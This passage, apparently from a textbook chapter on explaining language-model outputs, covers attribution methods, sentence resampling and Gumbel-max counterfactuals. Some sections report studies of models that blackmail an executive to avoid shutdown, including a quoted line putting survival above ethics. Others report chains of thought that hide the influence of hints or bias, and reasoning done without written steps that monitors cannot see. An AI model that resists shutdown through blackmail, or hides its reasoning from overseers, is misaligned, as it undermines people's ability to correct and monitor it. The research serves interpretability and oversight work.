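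Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking such a result for an explanation in terms of the prompt. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution for it falls on the summary's preceding words. This shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one, and wouldn't establish that the source document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, a developer would have to keep the words already generated fixed and attribute to the document alone. With OLMoE, restricting attribution to the prompt in this way replaced nearly half of the top five prompt tokens.

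The choice of score had a similar effect. The rankings for a token's logit, probability and log-probability correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is a multiple of the gradient of the log-probability. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and the multiplier changes along it, so the two scores give more weight to different parts of the path.

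### When the attributions don't add up

Because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, completeness fails, and its Integrated Gradients attributions don't add up to the change in output. In each layer, a router scores several blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real text, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. The slopes that Integrated Gradients adds up along the path don't include this jump. If an output rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps by 1 halfway, the total change is 2, but the slopes add up to only 1.

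Nguyen measured the missing amount as a percentage of the change in output for 60 questions. The median was 56 percent with 20 points on the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200, so the usual remedy of adding more points did not work reliably. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had selected for the real text, the median fell from 37 percent at 50 points to 17 percent at 200, a much smaller but still sizeable error.

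The attributions were still useful. In a test that deleted the top-ranked tokens, they beat random rankings for 91 percent of the generated tokens, and their performance depended little on the size of the missing amount. Nguyen also notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness, so it doesn't strictly apply here. Lacking completeness doesn't make the attributions more informative, however.

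### Tracing influence through the generated text

Holding the generated text fixed has a cost. In the example at the start of this section, "not" had an importance of only 0.05 for the final "Yes", because nearly all of its influence had passed through the sentence "It is praise". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It works on top of any ordinary attribution method, usually with whole sentences as the units:

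1. For each generated sentence, score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the answer.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Pass the share of each generated sentence back to the sentences that influenced it, until all of it has reached the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has sentences P and Q, and the model writes a working step followed by an answer. The step gets 0.8 of its influence from P and 0.2 from Q. The answer gets 0.6 from the step, 0.1 from P and 0.3 from Q. Looking only at direct influence, Q matters three times as much as P. CAGE adds the indirect part:

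P: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

Q: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

P now ranks higher. For longer answers, the same calculation adds up the influence along every route. If A is the table of direct shares, the total is A + A² + A³ + ..., which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average, but the gain ranged from about 4 percent for Integrated Gradients to about 90 percent for replacing sentences one at a time. The test assumes that the model used every sentence a correct solution needs, so it partly measures plausibility. The deletion tests are better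 evidence of faithfulness. In those, CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11 percent for two of the datasets and 16 percent for the arithmetic problems.

The second step of the method discards negative scores, which represent evidence against a sentence. Walker and Ewetz explain that these scores would cancel one another or grow out of control as they pass through the graph, and their results got worse when they kept the negative scores. But a word such as "bad" in the toy review can count for or against the same conclusion, so its score needs a sign. CAGE also assumes that influence combines linearly, so it can't represent a step that depends on two facts together.

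One of their examples shows how easy it is to read too much into the graph. They asked a model to list some of the facts in a prompt, then used CAGE to explain the last two it listed. CAGE also gave weight to the fact listed first, which they take as a sign that the model was keeping track of what it had already used. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the earlier sentence had influenced the later ones for any other reason, because CAGE automatically passes weight from a generated sentence to its source.

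### Removing a sentence and generating the rest again

CAGE analyses one answer that the model happened to write. To learn what the model would have written if a sentence had been different, someone has to run the model again. This matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut such a chain just before one sentence and had the model generate the rest 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place, then compared the final answers:

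importance of sentence i = D( p(answer | a different sentence i) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence i) )

D is relative entropy, the measure that Madhyastha and Jain used to compare seeds. If the model reaches the right answer in 80 percent of runs with the sentence and 50 percent with a different one, the sentence's importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

The formula specifies a "different" sentence because the model often writes much the same sentence again. If it did so in half of the new runs, 65 percent of all the new runs would give the right answer, and the importance would seem to be only 0.06. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning, judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings.

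The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 runs per sentence, analysing an average chain takes about 14,400 runs, or about 30 million tokens if the new text is as long as the text it replaces. Even then, a proportion near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 100 runs are too few to detect small effects.

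Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer, more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In an older test, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, calculations matter most. The results can differ because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but almost certain to follow once the model has chosen a plan.

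In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first applied the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of runs that ended correctly rose sharply. The forced-answer test missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

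Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence inside the model, using attention between sentences and the effect of blocking that attention. They regard the agreement with resampling as support for their approach, but the correlations were only about 0.2. Some of the disagreement must come from sampling error, and some arises because blocking attention shows direct effects while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also gives the model an out-of-distribution input, which resampling avoids because the model itself writes every replacement.

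### When the removed sentence comes back

A model can also return to a removed idea several sentences later, because the problem and the earlier reasoning that led to the idea are still there. The original sentence then looks unimportant even if the model can't reach its answer without the idea. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore removed the idea each time it returned. They call the number of removals needed its resilience, and calculate importance from only those runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere in the remaining text:

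D( p(answer | nothing like sentence i from that point on) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence i) )

This corrects one problem but can introduce another, because the runs in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. If a model skips checking its arithmetic mainly when the problem has turned out to be easy, the runs without a check could have better answers, which would make checking look harmful.

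Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario designed by Anthropic researchers. A model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. They collected 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four removals and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations.

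The result is good evidence about those sentences but weaker evidence about the motive. In every run, the prompt still contained the emails announcing the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A concern for survival could have affected the plan without appearing in a sentence of its own. Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out.

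They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by people or copied from other chains usually changed the outcome very little. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail entirely. Editing a chain of thought by hand may therefore lead us to underestimate its influence, much as deleting words can mislead us about a classifier.

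### Influences that the text does not mention

A sentence in a model's chain of thought can carry the influence of a hint without mentioning the hint. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions for which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and generated the rest 100 times.

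The more of the chain the researchers copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint. The overall rise is partly a result of selecting chains that end in the hinted answer, since any such chain has to lead there eventually. A comparison with chains that reached the same answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint. The gradual rise is still evidence against the idea that the chains contain one obviously false step.

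A test with job applications gave similar results. A model decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. The kinds of sentences in its reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The reasoning chains almost never mentioned race or gender, so a person reading one of them would have had little chance of noticing the bias, which became visible only across many chains.

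Resampling measures only the influence that passes through the written text. If a model has effectively settled on an answer before it starts writing, every sentence will have an importance near zero, and resampling can't show what determined the answer. This limit is becoming more serious. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit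 for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. If so, written steps will probably show less of the reasoning as models improve. The experiments in *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* used open models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model might do much more of the same work without writing it down.

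### Replaying the same random draws

Resampling shows how often changing the input would change the answer. Someone who has received one particular answer may instead want to know whether that answer would have been different if the input had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats these as separate questions, distinguishing the effect of an intervention from a counterfactual about a single past event. Answering the counterfactual question requires changing the input while keeping the random draws the same.

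This requires separating the luck from the probabilities, which the Gumbel-max method does. For each possible token t, the program adds a random number gₜ to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest log pₜ + gₜ

Each random number gₜ comes from the Gumbel distribution, so gₜ = −log(−log u) for a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this distribution, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so it produces the same distribution of texts as ordinary sampling. Unlike in ordinary sampling, a program can keep the random numbers and reuse them.

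*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4. If the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, adding them to the log probabilities gives totals of −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 for A and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 for B, so the model writes A. If an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and the random numbers stay the same, the totals become −0.16 and −0.70, and the model still writes A. If the edit instead makes the probabilities equal, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes B.

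Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can reproduce the numbers exactly. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a finished text whose random numbers nobody saved. If the model wrote A, we know only that A had the higher total, which many pairs of random numbers could have produced. They therefore draw at random from the numbers that would have produced the observed text. A second run can give a different counterfactual, which is another case of explainer randomness.

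The table compares replaying recovered numbers with drawing new ones, after the model has written A at a probability of 0.6.

| New probability of A | Chance of A with the same luck | Chance of A with a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the edit made A more likely, so it can't have caused the switch to B. A new draw would produce B 30 percent of the time anyway, and someone who compared only the two texts might think the edit caused a change that was due to chance.

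Chatzi and colleagues changed the name "Captain Lyra" in a story to "Captain Maeve" and had the model generate the text again. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original random numbers, it stayed the same for more than a sentence, but then ended happily instead of sadly. Since the random numbers were the same, the new name had altered some of the probabilities enough to change the plot. In a test with 2,000 prompts, texts generated with reused random numbers were closer to the originals than texts generated with new ones.

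They also had Llama 3 8B invent people for a census, then changed each person's sex and replayed the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the median incomes of the invented men and women would have missed this, because the two medians were the same.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, but only 54.6 percent of the replayed sentences about the Louvre did so, and the rest still mentioned Paris. The edit also affected unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, where the replayed text differed from the original by 10 to 15 percent. Other ways of altering a model had larger side effects.

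Long texts are also a problem, because each random number is tied to a token position. If an edit adds one word, the number that helped to choose the 20th token of the original now applies to a different point in the sentence. From then on, the two texts still share the same random numbers, but the numbers no longer apply to matching parts of the text.

### An assumption about the noise

The results also depend on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Another standard method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number u. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the model writes B. An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

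With Gumbel-max, the model would certainly have written B again, because B became more likely relative to C and stayed level with A. With the other method, B's stretch originally ran from 0.2 to 0.4, so u was in that range. After the edit, A's stretch runs from 0 to 0.4, so the model would certainly have written A. Both methods produce every token with the right probability before and after the edit, so we can't tell which one is correct from any amount of generated text, or from experiments that change the prompt and draw again.

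Supporters of Gumbel-max value its stability, meaning that it switches to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original's. Ravfogel and colleagues also appeal to its long use in models of human choice. These are reasons to prefer it, but not evidence that it describes how a given text came about. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) call it a modelling choice rather than a discovered structure. They recover random numbers from student essays, though the students didn't write them by Gumbel-max sampling from a language model. This doesn't undermine their aim of producing improved essays that stay close to the originals, but it would matter if someone presented the result as what the student would otherwise have written.

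When a model runs on a known program, the uncertainty disappears, because anyone can read the sampling method in the code. Whether an edit would have changed a particular answer is then a fact about that program, though a different program with identical probabilities could give the opposite result. To tell users this, a company would have to record its sampling method and the state of its random number generator when the model wrote the answer. The state takes up only a few numbers per token, but nobody can work it out from the text alone.
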